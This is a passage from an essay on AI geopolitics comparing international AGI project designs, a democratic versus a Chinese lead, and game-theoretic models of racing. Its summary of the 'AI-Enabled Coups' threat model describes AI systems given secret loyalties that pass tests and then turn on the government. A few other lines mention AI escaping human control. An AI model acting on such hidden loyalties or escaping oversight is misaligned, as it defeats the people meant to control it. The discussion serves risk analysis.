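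The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that follow the project's rules would share another 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to later members, including companies. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

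A written rule would not stop a government from taking over the data centres once they contained AGI, so the plan adds physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. In a note to a copy of the plan, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the kill switches. A milder alternative would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned.

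Countries that did not join would still benefit if they stayed "in good standing", which means not training very large models without permission and not attacking members. They would get cheap access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, promises that the project would not use AI against their sovereignty, and 10 per cent of the profits. Half of that share would go to countries equally and half by population. If every country qualified, Zambia would receive about 0.04 per cent of the profits. On profits of $10 trillion a year, that would be $4 billion, or nearly $200 for each Zambian. Zambia would have next to no influence on what the project did. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

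MacAskill calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. In a companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it, so it matters who runs the project. They still prefer a coalition of democracies to a global vote, partly because the United States would probably reject a global vote and proceed alone. They also cite a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

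They also argue that a global vote would add little diversity of moral views, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion is a gain of only one. But the second step brings in more than 7 billion people, and the first only a hundred million. Orders of magnitude may be a fair measure of the variety of opinion, but they are a poor measure of how many people have a complaint about being left out.

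### Chips as a reward, and shares for sale

Other researchers have proposed different ways to share control. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a stricter plan in which only one institution in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI, with a global moratorium on everyone else. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes reaching a joint project in smaller steps, through four institutions.

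Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would then set common standards, check that countries followed them and help spread the benefits. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import the most advanced chips only if they met those standards. Finally, the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would train frontier models in a public–private partnership.

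The chip agreement would make a country's access depend on its behavior, not on whether it was an ally. Belfield notes that this would give even China a path to fewer restrictions if it could offer verifiable assurances, which the existing controls did not. But he expects the United States to make the final decisions in the joint project. Allies could speak up or withdraw, taking their money, chips or researchers with them, but they would have no formal vote.

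Bostrom favours selling shares in AGI companies over negotiating a treaty. Under his open global investment model, one or more AGI companies would stay in private hands, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could invest in them. Some shares might carry one vote and others a thousand, with the more powerful classes open only to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. If rich and powerful people everywhere owned shares, many of them would resist a government that tried to take over the companies.

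Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude everyone who isn't American. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A national project in which all Americans held equal stakes would score about 0.96, and he estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, so both are extremely unequal. Under Bostrom's model, a person's influence would depend mainly on wealth rather than nationality, and a farmer in Zambia would benefit only through taxes, charities or a public fund. He admits the inequity but asks what realistic alternative would give her more. Forethought's plan is one possible answer, since it reserves profits for Zambia without asking it to invest.

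The table compares these designs with the coalition that Amodei described in June 2026.

| Proposal | Members | Who decides | Treatment of outsiders | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Like-minded democracies, then others that meet its standards | Each country keeps authority over its own affairs | No chips for adversaries; staying out becomes less attractive | Not covered by his six principles |
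| Forethought | Nine founders; other countries and large companies can buy in | The United States on most matters; two-thirds majorities on major ones | Benefits for countries in good standing; no AI trade for the rest | No withdrawal procedure, but kill switches and terms that expire |
| Belfield | The United States, democratic allies and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | Chips for countries that meet safety standards | Allies and companies can withdraw |
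| Bostrom | Anyone who can buy shares | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | Indirect gains through taxes, public funds and charities | Sell the shares |

Forethought's founders would give up more independence than Amodei's members and get some control over the AI itself in return.

Forethought also differs from Amodei's 2024 essay in asking outside countries only to refrain from dangerous AI development and aggression, not to help promote democracy. A country like Zambia, which trains no frontier models, would qualify at once. But if a government refused, its patients would lose access to AI-designed medicine because of a decision they may have had no part in, so the objection to using foreign populations as leverage still applies.

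### From several projects to one

The most obvious objection to a joint project is that it would create the concentration of power its supporters fear. Wiblin raised this with MacAskill and said some people online had called the plan dystopian. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension" and said this was his main worry. But he thought that if a joint project were set up, the alternative would probably have been an American government project, which would be "a lot more worrying". Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, whereas five are unlikely to do so together. And if several countries wrote the AI's instructions, they would all want to forbid it from helping a leader seize power in any of them.

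MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate the point with a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. With one leader in charge, the risk is 20 per cent. If four leaders have to agree, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

The model assumes that the four leaders turn bad independently. A reader who commented on the note pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so one political movement could win in several countries. If there were a 5 per cent chance of one movement winning in all four, the risk would be at least 5 per cent, about thirty times the model's figure, though still well below 20 per cent. The model also assumes that all four have to agree, but under Forethought's plan the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. If it used that power to gain control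 of the project gradually, the kill switches and the divided weights would matter more than the votes.

A joint project would spread power more widely than an American government monopoly, but it might concentrate power more than a well-regulated market of competing companies would. Belfield estimates that a joint project might reduce the number of frontier efforts from perhaps four to one. MacAskill acknowledges the risk of concentration when he compares the project with private development.

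### Delay, leaks and China

A joint project might also be slow. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) answers that other countries need influence over only a few decisions, and that the United States could run the project day to day. That would save time but make control less shared. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years to negotiate, which may be too long if AGI is close. Bostrom's model could start at once because it relies on ordinary company law. Belfield compares his partnership to the American-led programme that built the F-35 fighter with allied money, and acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

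Secrets might leak from a project with many members. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and puts the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. He thinks allies could meet strict security standards, as they already do when they share military intelligence, and he would put the computers in the United States under American guard. Forethought's plan to spread the data centres among the founders would make it harder for the United States to seize them all, but would give foreign spies more places to attack.

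Whether the United States would join depends partly on what its allies could withhold. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to stop supplying these machines. Belfield thinks the allies could form a rival project but doubts the threat would be very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China.

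Belfield would exclude China from an allied project because of the risk of espionage, but he expects such a project to frighten China less than an American one would. Secretly persuading several allies to launch a surprise attack would be hard, and the records they needed to check on one another could also help reassure Beijing. China might still see the project as an opposing bloc with better technology, and MacAskill and Hadshar note that other countries would find it harder to restrain a coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

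MacAskill would invite China to join, though not as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in making chips, to make Chinese participation more likely. If China only stayed in good standing, it would get about 0.9 per cent of the profits for giving up its most advanced AI work. That is more than the rival needed in the earlier example, where only wealth mattered. But a government that feared for its survival, or wanted equal standing with Washington, would probably refuse. Bostrom likewise says the chance to buy shares would not currently make America's rivals abandon their own AGI projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

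MacAskill's support for a joint project has weakened. He told Wiblin that after exploring the subject he decided he could contribute more elsewhere. In the notes to his January 2026 plan, he says he has become "more hesitant" about whether such a project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. If he is right about both, there is less need for a single project with the power to stop everyone else, and a stronger case for his first option, a leading country in which several companies share the power.

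## Would a democratic lead be better for the whole world?

Even MacAskill's joint project would put the United States and its democratic allies in charge. He and Amodei both assume that people everywhere, including the billions with no vote in any of those countries, would be better off if democracies led than if China did. The impartial case for a democratic lead depends on that assumption, which supporters of the case often treat as obvious.

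### A question from a non-citizen

Tomás B. (2025) posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members have long worried about AI. He asked for the argument that AGI built under the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than AGI built under the US government (USG). He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it. He is neither American nor Chinese, so he wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. It wasn't obvious to him that he should cheer for either.

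In the most popular answer, Erich Grunewald set aside the two countries' values and argued that secrecy and censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project. He cited the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID as a precedent. American courts, journalists, voters and charities could also obstruct anyone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. Both points matter to people in other countries, since someone in Kenya can read a warning that an engineer publishes in San Francisco.

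Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, thought the first question was which country's labs were more likely to build a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted. In his view, far fewer people in China were working on this. Mitchell Porter replied by citing a May 2024 survey by Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety. China therefore had a safety research field, though it was smaller and less visible.

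Someone else in the discussion expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more equally than American billionaires would. Wagner answered that Xi Jinping opposes what Xi calls "welfarism", and that American voters who lost their jobs to AI could change their government's whole economic philosophy within a few elections. That may be right, but both were talking about sharing within a country, and neither explained why the American or Chinese government would send money to people in Lagos.

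Grunewald also doubted that anyone will get to choose between American and Chinese AGI. The more realistic choice, in his view, is whether China gets it three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. This limits how much the comparison between the two should count in judging a policy. Suppose chip controls would cut the chance of a Chinese-dominated world from 10 per cent to 8. An impartial person should then credit the controls with only 2 per cent of the difference in value between that world and the alternative, before subtracting any harm they do.

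### Trillions of future people

The most systematic comparison by an effective altruist is OscarD's *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025). OscarD works on international AI governance. He isn't American but has American friends, and he wondered whether he preferred an American lead merely because of his circumstances. He takes a fairly utilitarian view and considers a case in which AI dominance gives China control over the far future, including space settlement.

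He begins with the usual reasons for disliking the CCP, which he thinks are weaker over the long run than they seem. One is that China persecutes Uyghurs and Tibetans. He expects that in a future under CCP control nearly everyone would be culturally Han Chinese, because the state would have assimilated minorities, perhaps brutally, or left them out of its space colonies. Today's population of about 12 million Uyghurs would be roughly one person in a million in a population of ten trillion, so their suffering, however terrible, would hardly change the total for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare.

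OscarD then argues that rulers need repression only if they fear losing power, and that a party with superintelligence might have nothing to fear. If tiny drones could stop any violent uprising, the party could let people say what they liked. He admits that entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed in this way, and that speech may not be worth much if it can't change anything. He also thinks superintelligence might let central planners do as well as markets, or at least avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation, which caused one of the worst famines in history. He concludes that the average person in a CCP-led future might live fairly well.

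He objects that such a future would probably miss most of what is possible. He thinks the best futures may depend on moral discoveries nobody has yet made, just as earlier generations discovered that the interests of peasants, women and animals mattered. His impression is that most of those changes began in the West. He expects a society that tolerates strange ideas to make more such discoveries than one ruled by a few party leaders. He attributes China's weaker pluralism to its system of government rather than its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more pluralistic.

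To illustrate the argument, suppose a fairly good future is worth 10 points and the best possible one 100. If a Chinese-led future is certain to be worth 10, and an American-led one has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 100, the American-led future is worth 28 on average. Its 18-point advantage comes entirely from the 20 per cent chance of the best future.

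The same structure makes the conclusion fragile. One reader, Elias Au-Yeung, suggested that an American-led future was more variable, so the worst outcomes might also be more likely. If that future also had a 20 per cent chance of being as bad as the best future is good, its average value would fall to 6, below China's 10. Nobody knows any of these probabilities even to within a factor of several.

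I would also be more reluctant than OscarD to set present persecution aside. How a government treats an unpopular minority is evidence about how it would treat future ones, which could include trillions of digital minds if those turn out to be conscious.

 

### Replies, and a survey about hell

OscarD noted that the moral views he likes best, such as utilitarianism and longtermism, are more common in the West. Wei Dai, a commenter whose family has a history with the CCP, replied that the views OscarD would find most repellent are also more common there, especially the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. Wei Dai was torn and said he "may actually slightly prefer" a CCP-dominated future, though he thought both outcomes were very risky.

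David Althaus answered him in February 2026 with a survey. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with about 10 to 14 per cent of Americans, even though most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Althaus is a co-author of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which describes the study in full. It covered 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, of whom 1,084 passed the quality checks. To count as consistent, respondents had to do three things:

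- agree with a statement such as that we should create hell if it didn't exist;
- choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain;
- say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

On the statement about creating hell, the full study reports a wider gap than Althaus's comment does, with 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

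Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully, but random clicking can't easily explain the gap. Someone who answered at random would meet all three conditions only about 4 per cent of the time, so random answers would lower the Chinese figure. A habit of agreeing with statements and choosing the strongest option could raise it. The study also recruited its British and main American samples through one online panel and its Chinese sample through another, and none of the samples was representative. On the statement about hell alone, 18 to 20 per cent of respondents agreed on the first panel and 51 to 57 per cent in the four countries on the second, a difference too large for nationality alone to explain.

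The survey weakens Wei Dai's claim that belief in eternal punishment counts against the West. It is much less informative about what a Chinese superintelligence would do, because ordinary Chinese people would not be giving it instructions.

Other readers questioned whether today's political systems would matter at all. One, writing as titotal, pointed out that the outlook of China's leaders has changed several times in a century and that powerful AI might change it again. OscarD replied that superintelligence could also lead to lock-in. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that if AI concentrates power, the leaders' own attitudes, especially whether they want to become wiser, will matter more than the system that produced them. On that view, we should compare particular leaders, and the comparison could change with every American election.

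### A party that guards its power

According to a more recent argument, from 2026, the CCP's intolerance of rivals, one of its worst traits, could be an advantage. An AI that escaped human control would threaten the party's rule, so the party might be quicker to stop it than an American government that is reluctant to interfere with private companies. The CCP has already put other aims ahead of AI progress. It turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington cleared them for export, and it publicised court rulings that protected workers whose employers wanted to replace them with AI.

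Neither example proves much about rogue AI. Refusing American chips helps Chinese chipmakers, which could strengthen China's position later. And a government can't stop a dangerous system it doesn't know about, even if it wants to. Officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, and a Chinese engineer who went to the press would risk prison. There is little evidence about whether the party's readiness to act would outweigh its poorer information.

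Even if the argument succeeds, it supports having a nervous government in the lead only while AI might escape control. Once that danger had passed, the same nervousness about rivals would be a reason to fear that government.

### What democracies do for their own citizens

The evidence about how governments have treated people so far is much better. Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues found in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that countries that become democratic are about 20 per cent richer per head after 25 years than they would otherwise have been. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Voters punish governments that let them starve, and newspapers report where people are hungry, so those governments know where help is needed.

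Democracies and autocracies differ most sharply in their records of mass killing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30 per cent to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3 per cent to democracies. These shares aren't adjusted for how few people lived in democracies for most of that time, and they rest on classifications that the study describes as uncertain. But only enormous errors would reverse the ranking.

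China is a partial exception to the pattern on living standards. It was poorer than democratic India in the 1970s and is now several times richer, and it has eliminated malaria. Sen himself, writing with Jean Drèze, stressed that China had cut everyday mortality much faster than India, despite the famine. Today's CCP is also very different from Mao's. The study of fanaticism describes it as a pragmatic technocracy, though one that is still authoritarian and enforces ideological conformity. So the historical averages probably exaggerate how badly China would treat its subjects if it led in AI, but they still give good reason to expect democracies to do better.

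### What democracies do for foreigners

In 1943 between two and three million people died of famine in Bengal. Britain, which ruled it, was a democracy with a fairly free press, but Bengalis had no vote in British elections. India has had no famine on that scale since independence. Sen's finding that democracies prevent famine holds for people who can vote out the government responsible for them. Under a democratic lead in AI, most of humanity would have no vote in the leading countries, much like Bengalis under British rule.

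Selectorate theory, as Goldstein and Salib present it in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), explains why democracies provide public goods. It assumes that leaders want to stay in office and must satisfy a "winning coalition", the supporters whose backing they can't do without. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend. A dictator who depends on 100 generals can give each of them $1 million. A president who depends on 50 million voters could give each only $2, so building roads or funding research that all of them can use is a cheaper way to please them.

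Foreigners are outside the coalition in both cases. They benefit when a public good spills over to them, as medical research does, but a leader gains nothing by building them a road. She might gain by taking something from them and giving it to her voters. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, one of the theory's creators, and George Downs tested a related prediction in *Intervention and Democracy* (2006) and found that military interventions, including those by democracies, seldom made the target country more democratic and often made it less so. An elected leader wants a foreign government that will do what her voters want, and a government that answers to its own people may refuse.

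The record on war fits this fairly well. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds robust evidence that two democracies are unlikely to fight each other, but only weak evidence that democracies fight less in general. The United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. Since China's last full-scale war, in 1979, the United States has invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, which supports the complaint in Current Affairs that it is the more aggressive of the two. Part of the difference may be due to power, since until recently China could not have sent an army to the other side of the world. That makes it hard to predict what China would do with a lead in AI, but it also means that we can't infer from the American constitution that the United States would be benevolent.

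Democracies have done better on aid and migration. The American programme against AIDS, which George W. Bush began in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives by the government's own estimate, most of them in Africa. About one American resident in seven was born abroad, compared with fewer than one in a thousand people in China. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* saw this as a reason for outsiders to prefer the United States, because people from almost anywhere have relatives there who wish them well. Immigrants who become citizens can also vote, which gives their old countries a little indirect influence.

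But this generosity has depended on goodwill, which can end. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the United States Agency for International Development, which had delivered much of the country's foreign aid. The patients who relied on it could not vote on the decision or challenge it in court. Countries that relied on the leading democracy for AI-designed medicines could lose access in the same way.

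The evidence therefore somewhat favours democracies in their treatment of foreigners, mainly because of aid, openness to migrants and peace with one another. It favours them much more strongly in their treatment of their own citizens. People in Japan or Canada could reasonably expect to do well under an American lead, but people in Iran or Venezuela have less reason to.

### Would the leader stay democratic?

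All of this assumes that the leading democracy stays democratic. For the first time in over 50 years, the *Democracy Report* from Sweden's V-Dem Institute, in its 2026 edition, does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. According to Particle News' *V-Dem 2026 Report Finds Unprecedented US Democratic Decline Under Trump*, the country's score fell by 24 per cent in 2025, and it dropped from 20th place to 51st out of 179. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes that V-Dem still counts it as an electoral democracy, with free and fair elections. But the country has lost checks on the president and respect for the rule of law.

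Grunewald was counting on those safeguards. Still, when a reader raised the risk of American backsliding, OscarD replied that this risk was better than the certainty of an autocracy in China. That answer is fair as long as the risk stays well below certainty, and a country that still holds free elections can reverse course.

AI might make reversal much harder. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a takeover in the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The people who build AI could give it secret loyalties, so that military robots would pass every test and then turn on the government. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers. Past coups needed the cooperation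 of many people, any of whom could refuse, but these three routes would not.

A lead over other countries might increase this danger, because fewer outsiders could resist whoever captured the leading project. Proposals for shared control are partly a response to that.

Even a small risk of collapse adds up over a long enough time. If a democracy has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving 459 periods is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1 per cent. If the periods are years, it will almost certainly have fallen within five centuries, which is a short time by longtermist standards.

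The calculation assumes that the risk stays at 1 per cent in every period, which may well be wrong. If surviving each period halved the risk in the next, a democracy's chance of lasting for ever would be about 98 per cent. AI could reduce the risk over time if it helped citizens monitor their government, or increase it if it made government surveillance easier.

The calculation also leaves out the chance that a fallen democracy recovers. If democracies have a 1 per cent chance of falling each year and autocracies have a 3 per cent chance of becoming democratic, then in the long run a country will be democratic about three-quarters of the time, whichever system it started with. If AI made dictatorships impossible to overthrow and democracies kept falling at the same rate, every country would eventually become a dictatorship. So a democratic start affects the very far future only if democracies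 can push their risk of collapse close to zero. It matters much more over the next few decades, because a democracy with a 1 per cent annual risk of falling has an 82 per cent chance of lasting 20 years.

### How strong are liberal institutions?

Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best system even for a future with superintelligence and settlements in space, and that longtermists underrate this system. They point out that Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and concluded that only a revolution could avert them, but did not foresee that voters would create the welfare state.

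They expect something similar with AI. If machines take most jobs, voters will demand a share of the proceeds, and will probably get it because they will outnumber the owners of AI. Elections also let people remove a bad government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy would have been better. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, because leaders will face stranger choices and mistakes could last longer.

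They also reply to an earlier paper which argued that AGI could make lock-in possible. That argument assumed a single institution with uncontested military and economic power. They say that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers work to prevent one. They see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to such an institution.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes several possible paths to a coup. Goldstein and Salib are persuasive about what voters would do if elections still decided who governed, but after a coup they wouldn't. Goldstein and Salib would have to show that courts and legislatures could still stop a president whose soldiers were machines, and most of their arguments assume that this has already happened.

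Their defence of liberalism also gives less support to a democratic *lead* than it might seem. In the future they imagine, countless self-governing communities trade with one another under a few common rules. A coalition with enough military superiority to overrule everyone else would be close to the dominant institution they think liberalism prevents. And when a policy hurts only foreigners, the voters who could correct it may not notice the harm.

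They do offer a useful warning against benevolent supremacy. Suppose a small group with good values could seize power and steer society towards a future worth half of the best possible, but had only a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. If failure were worth nothing, the attempt would be worth 10 per cent of the best on average. An ordinary liberal society that reliably reached 45 per cent would be far better, even though it never came as close to the ideal. Supporters of a democratic lead who plan to use it to remake the world should likewise weigh their chance of success against what an ordinary liberal society could reliably achieve.

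### What would change the comparison

OscarD's guess that a secure CCP would relax is partly testable, because the party's surveillance has improved enormously in the past 20 years. Chinese citizens are freer than they were under Mao, which fits his guess, but the mass detention of Uyghurs in one of the most closely watched places on earth counts against it. The case against a Chinese lead would weaken if the party loosened censorship as its control grew. If better technology kept bringing tighter control, OscarD's fairly comfortable Chinese-led future would look much less likely.

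On the American side, the best evidence would be whether the checks that V-Dem reports as weakened recover under a later president, and whether Congress and the courts get real control over the government's use of AI. If one person could direct the most capable systems and no one could refuse, the comparison would be between two autocrats, and it would be hard to say in advance which one a stranger should prefer.

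For people outside both countries, promises that a leading democracy could not easily withdraw would matter more than anything in its constitution. A treaty guaranteeing access to AI-designed medicines, with penalties a foreign court could enforce, would be good evidence that its lead would benefit them. So would a decision that helped foreigners at American voters' expense and survived a change of government. The American AIDS programme did this for more than 20 years, under presidents of both parties, before the cuts of 2025.

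A democratic lead currently looks better than a Chinese one for most people. The advantage is large for those who would otherwise live under the CCP's direct control, and smaller and less certain for everyone else. Arepo, another of OscarD's readers, accepted that the Chinese government may well be worse for welfare than most liberal democracies, but thought the tension created by trying to beat it could do more harm than its victory would.

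## Does trying to lead raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

Arepo's worry about trying to beat China did not depend on which country would make the better leader. Supporters of a democratic lead expect the attempt to make the world safer, because a country far enough ahead has time to be careful. Critics expect it to raise the risk of catastrophes such as human extinction, a permanent loss of control over AI, and nuclear war, because rivals will hurry to keep up. Both effects could occur together, since a policy might give the leader a year to spare and also persuade everyone else to skip safety tests.

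### Spending a lead on safety

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want a lead long enough to use part of it for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show what this would achieve. In the model, each developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Safety research extends the range, and ordinary AI research pushes the frontier. Tests can show a developer that its frontier is about to pass its range, but this helps only if the developer is in a position to stop.

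The model also shows how hurrying does harm. If AI progress goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it, so they know less about how to control AI at every level of capability. Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and will increasingly need AI to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that even if this is true of technical work, having advanced systems sooner does little to keep AGI out of the wrong hands or to produce a settlement that gives the loser of a race no reason to start a war. Faster AI progress also doesn't make legislatures work faster.

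A careful leader also controls only its own systems. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one of these projects could catch up while the leader was testing, the leader would have to stop it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in a decisive advantage expect this to happen. The winner could shut down rival programmes by threatening or attacking them. Aschenbrenner recommends that it instead wait until it has clearly won, then offer its rivals non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for giving up superintelligence. Both approaches require the winner to have already kept control of its own superintelligence.

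### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

People who say the United States has no choice but to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out that view with payoffs for two states, then revise the payoffs in three steps. The table shows what one state gets in each case.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
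| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings more benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

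Greater danger doesn't change that choice. It lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but a country still does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). So telling a government that racing is dangerous isn't enough if it already agrees and thinks it has no alternative. In the third row, the temptation to race alone is gone because a winner may not get a decisive advantage. In the fourth, mutual restraint is worth more because countries that cooperate can reduce the risks of AI together.

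The result is a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to help will go after a rabbit. With the final numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. At even odds, for instance, holding back is worth 2.5 on average and racing is worth 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-in-three figure is an illustration. But unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, trust can change a state's decision in a stag hunt.

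The last revision, which raises the value of cooperation from 3 to 5, matters most. If cooperation is worth 5, the game is a stag hunt even if racing alone is still worth 4. If cooperation stays at 3, a state has nothing to lose by racing. The argument therefore depends on how much states would gain from a workable agreement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing one. Leaders may also rank the outcomes differently from their people. Mutual restraint could be best for both Americans and Chinese even if one of their leaders would still prefer to win.

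Each payoff measures how well one country does, but an impartial person would count both countries and everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that we can add the two states' payoffs. In the second row, a state whose rival is already racing gains a point by joining in, but the total for the two falls from 4 to 2. A patriot would join the race, but an impartialist would do so only if the rival's victory would be much worse for the world than the table implies.

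Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also liken AI to a stag hunt, but with a different argument. They compare a true race to the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* where two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. If one swerves, the other does best to keep going, but if neither swerves, both die. They think AI is different because one country's use of a model doesn't use it up. Anyone can run DeepSeek's open models, for example. Countries can therefore gain together from trade and from avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating in response.

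That seems right about medicine and commerce, but two rivals can't both have military superiority. The cliff may also be a better comparison than Babic and Wong allow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be worse than being dominated. If so, the payoff when both race could drop below 0, and a state that was sure its rival would never stop racing should stop itself. Each state would then have a reason to look reckless, which is a bad incentive for two nuclear powers.

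### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and mainly want to survive. But the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities advanced too fast for rivals to keep pace, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it. Rivals who saw such a system coming might attack first. Even if none of this happened, whoever controlled the system would have enormous power over the citizens of the state that built it.

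The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies to racing to superintelligence, not to keeping a general technological advantage, which need not involve such a race. The paper is also optimistic about inspections because it expects a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in late 2026. The leading companies' most capable models are general-purpose systems that write software and help with research, so inspectors would have to judge how capable a system was, not what kind of project had produced it.

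*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, asks how likely a catastrophe must be before racing alone stops being attractive. Let *W* be what the winner gains and the loser loses, *D* the harm that a catastrophe does to each side, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A side that builds it alone expects

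(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

which is more than 0 only if *q* is less than *W* / (*W* + *D*). Below that threshold the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The post quotes a writer, Hunter Ash, who thinks a halt makes sense only if the risk is well over 50 per cent. That would be true only for someone who thought a catastrophe no worse than winning is good. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so for them the threshold could matter.

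The worse a state expects losing the race to be, the more it needs to trust that its rival has stopped. A government that expects defeat to mean subjugation will want much better evidence of this. The harm of losing doesn't affect the threshold, though, because it plays no part in the choice between building alone and nobody building.

In this model, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an impartial person gains nothing from either side's victory and should refuse any risk of catastrophe. That conclusion is hasty because the model includes no benefits from AI except power over the loser. One reader of the post pointed out that superintelligence might allow some people alive today to live far longer instead of dying of old age.

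### What the follower does

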